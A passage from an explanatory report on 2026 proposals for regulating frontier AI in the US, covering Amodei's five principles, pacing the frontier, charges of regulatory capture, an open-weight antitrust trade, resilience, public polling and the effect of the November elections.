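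None of these proposals had become law by early December. In late August, a Democratic supporter of the FRONTIER Act was still pushing for a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Without a floor vote, it is hard to know how much opposition the bills would face.

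### Slowing development

Other proposals would control how fast AI improves. In the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July, employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison counted 1,324 signatories by early August, among them Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter is a request for the tools to slow development, so people could sign it without agreeing on when to use them.

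Amodei made a stronger request in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

On 30 November Amodei outlined five principles for a law. Stanton (2026) sets them out in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

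- **Risk assessments:** companies would assess each new leading model when they began training it or using it internally, and would report serious incidents.
- **Testing:** government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would work inside every leading company.
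- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a company would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** the law would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the industry.

The power to block is much broader than in the October draft and covers training as well as release. Amodei would also require a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He still opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first.

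The waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen put at 60 to 90 days, would delay progress by less than its length. Suppose a company could build its next model in six months using its newest one, which makes research 50% faster than the old one did. If it has to use the old model for the first three months, it does only two months' worth of the work in that time. It then needs another four months and finishes one month late. If the newest model made research three times as fast, the company would finish two months late. The rule would therefore matter more as AI did more of the research.

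A company could try to avoid the wait by making several small improvements, none of them "significantly greater" than the last. Open weights would also cause a problem, because companies in countries without the rule can use a strong model in their own research the day a developer publishes it.

### Regulatory capture

Other AI companies supported some limits on AI the day Amodei published his outline. VandeHei and Allen report that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. Yet *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic for Amodei's proposals. Both accounts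 can be right, since companies can support limits on AI without supporting the ones Anthropic prefers.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big companies can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He had already suggested in September that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which drew attention to the issue, was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

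This objection, like the one about the cost of a licence, is weaker against rules that cover only the largest models, as Amodei's outline does. Safety advocates add that small models can be dangerous too, particularly if people can download and modify them.

Critics who want more regulation are also suspicious of letting AI companies shape it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He objects to letting Amodei, whose company was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, decide how to slow it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants rules but would not leave them to Anthropic and OpenAI.

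Amodei replies that nobody should rely on big technology companies to regulate themselves, because one careless company could endanger the public even if the others behaved well. He also points to delays that Anthropic has accepted. It postponed training its next model from November to January, and it now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research to improve later ones. These delays suggest that he means at least some of what he says, but they don't show that Anthropic should write the law.

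The October draft suggests that industry influence can also make a law too weak. Sacks worries about rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and Hashim about rules that those companies would meet too easily. A public drafting process with independent experts would help with both problems.

### A trade for open weights

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants American companies to publish more models. In its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer note that leading companies want protection from antitrust law, which can restrict cooperation between competitors. The companies say they need to work together against security threats such as model theft. The paper proposes giving this protection to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule.

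Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation, as under the tiered rules, but the plan also gives companies a reason to publish. Regular American releases are meant to win users back from Chinese models, which are popular mainly because they are cheap.

The trade would be optional, so a company that valued secrecy more than antitrust protection could decline it, and a company that never asked for protection could publish a dangerous model without the evaluation. The trade might lead to more safe open models, but it could not replace a rule for dangerous ones.

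### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) put more weight on preparing society for AI. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They call resilience the most neglected defence.

Measures such as faster software updates and checks on DNA orders protect against any model, no matter who published it, and need no agreement with China. OpenAI's blueprint also includes spending on biological defence, cybersecurity and protection for critical infrastructure. Few people seem to oppose such measures in principle, so the main problem is that they are neglected. They also take time, especially against biological threats, so a government might still want to delay some models.

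### What forum readers feared

Readers of online forums have raised blunter objections to licensing. One proposal would require people to take a course of five to twelve hours and pass an exam before using advanced AI. An international body would set the requirements. A reader replied that committees and pressure groups would fill the licence with arbitrary rules, and that governments would be more likely to use it against competitors than for safety. The reader also did not want China and Russia to have a vote on what software people may use.

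Whether that could happen depends on the design. Under jurisdictional certification, China could help write the standards, but an American regulator would issue American licences under American law. The fear is much more justified for MIRI's draft treaty, under which a Chinese inspector could refuse permission for a training run in another country.

Under another proposal, approved developers would share their code with each other under a regulator's supervision. Readers objected that this amounted to nationalising AI and that somebody would leak the code. Its proponent answered that academics and civil society groups could sit on the regulator's board, and that people could challenge its decisions in court. The proponent also thought the United States, Britain and the EU could start without everyone else, because companies that moved abroad would still need chips and customers.

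Amodei's June essay met similar distrust. One reader on a technology forum found it hard to see much of the essay as anything but propaganda for regulatory capture. A few comments are not enough to establish how common such views are, but the comments do point to powers a licensing law would need to limit.

### What the public wants

Polls show that Americans support AI regulation in general, but they reveal less about which kind:

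| Pollster and sample | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 5,410 US adults, August 2024 (published April 2025) | Whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly | 80% would keep the rules |
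| Future of Life Institute, 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | Whether and when anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for such restrictions, so its result deserves some extra caution, but the other two polls point the same way. Someone could give any of these answers with no opinion on whether a regulator should license training runs or restrict downloads. Answers may also change if a question mentions higher prices or losing access to a favourite model.

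In a late 2020 Ipsos poll across 28 countries, conducted for campaigners, 61% of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 21% favoured them. Opinion may have changed since then, because the war in Ukraine has made drones familiar to most people. People who oppose such weapons also might not support a treaty that their country's enemies refuse to sign.

### What the elections changed

In September, neither Trump nor the Republican Congress was in a hurry to act on the companies' requests, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. A spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that voters had shown they were "unhappy about AI" and that some Republicans might now cooperate.

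AI probably did not decide many of the races. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), it mattered mainly in some local contests and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favoured safety rules did well, which may make legislators less afraid of the industry.

Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects him to veto AI regulation and thinks a bipartisan majority large enough to override him is unlikely. Democrats could also put AI rules into a bill that presidents are reluctant to reject, such as the annual defence bill. Trump could still veto it, as he did in December 2020, though Congress overrode that veto within days.

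This route would suit rules on military AI better than it would suit a general licence. The elections also gave Democrats the power to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which they could use to obtain the secret review framework or investigate a military strike. The elections helped the international demands much less, because the president still conducts treaty negotiations.

### Which parts governments took up

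Governments have been most willing to adopt measures that give them information, such as tests and incident reports, and much less willing to accept a duty to reject a model or limits on their own armies.

| Demand | What governments took up | What they left out | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Voluntary reviews in the US; compulsory testing by developers in the EU | A general requirement for permission | Adopted in part |
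| Stricter rules for stronger open-weight models | Extra EU duties for models with systemic risk; a Chinese draft on exports | Withholding most dangerous open models | Adopted in part, but strongly opposed by industry |
| Accountability for military AI | A US Senate draft with records and a database of failures | Independent investigation and compensation for victims | Partly proposed, with resistance from the Pentagon to suppliers' limits |
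| A treaty on autonomous weapons | Talks on a draft until the end of 2028 | A commitment to binding rules | Opposed by Russia and the United States |
| An internationally agreed licence | A US–China channel for incidents | Certification of states, inspections and shared conditions for release | Mostly ignored |

The American government will stop a model when it wants to, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Sacks and other officials have resisted a law that would set general conditions for such decisions and could limit the government's freedom to make them.
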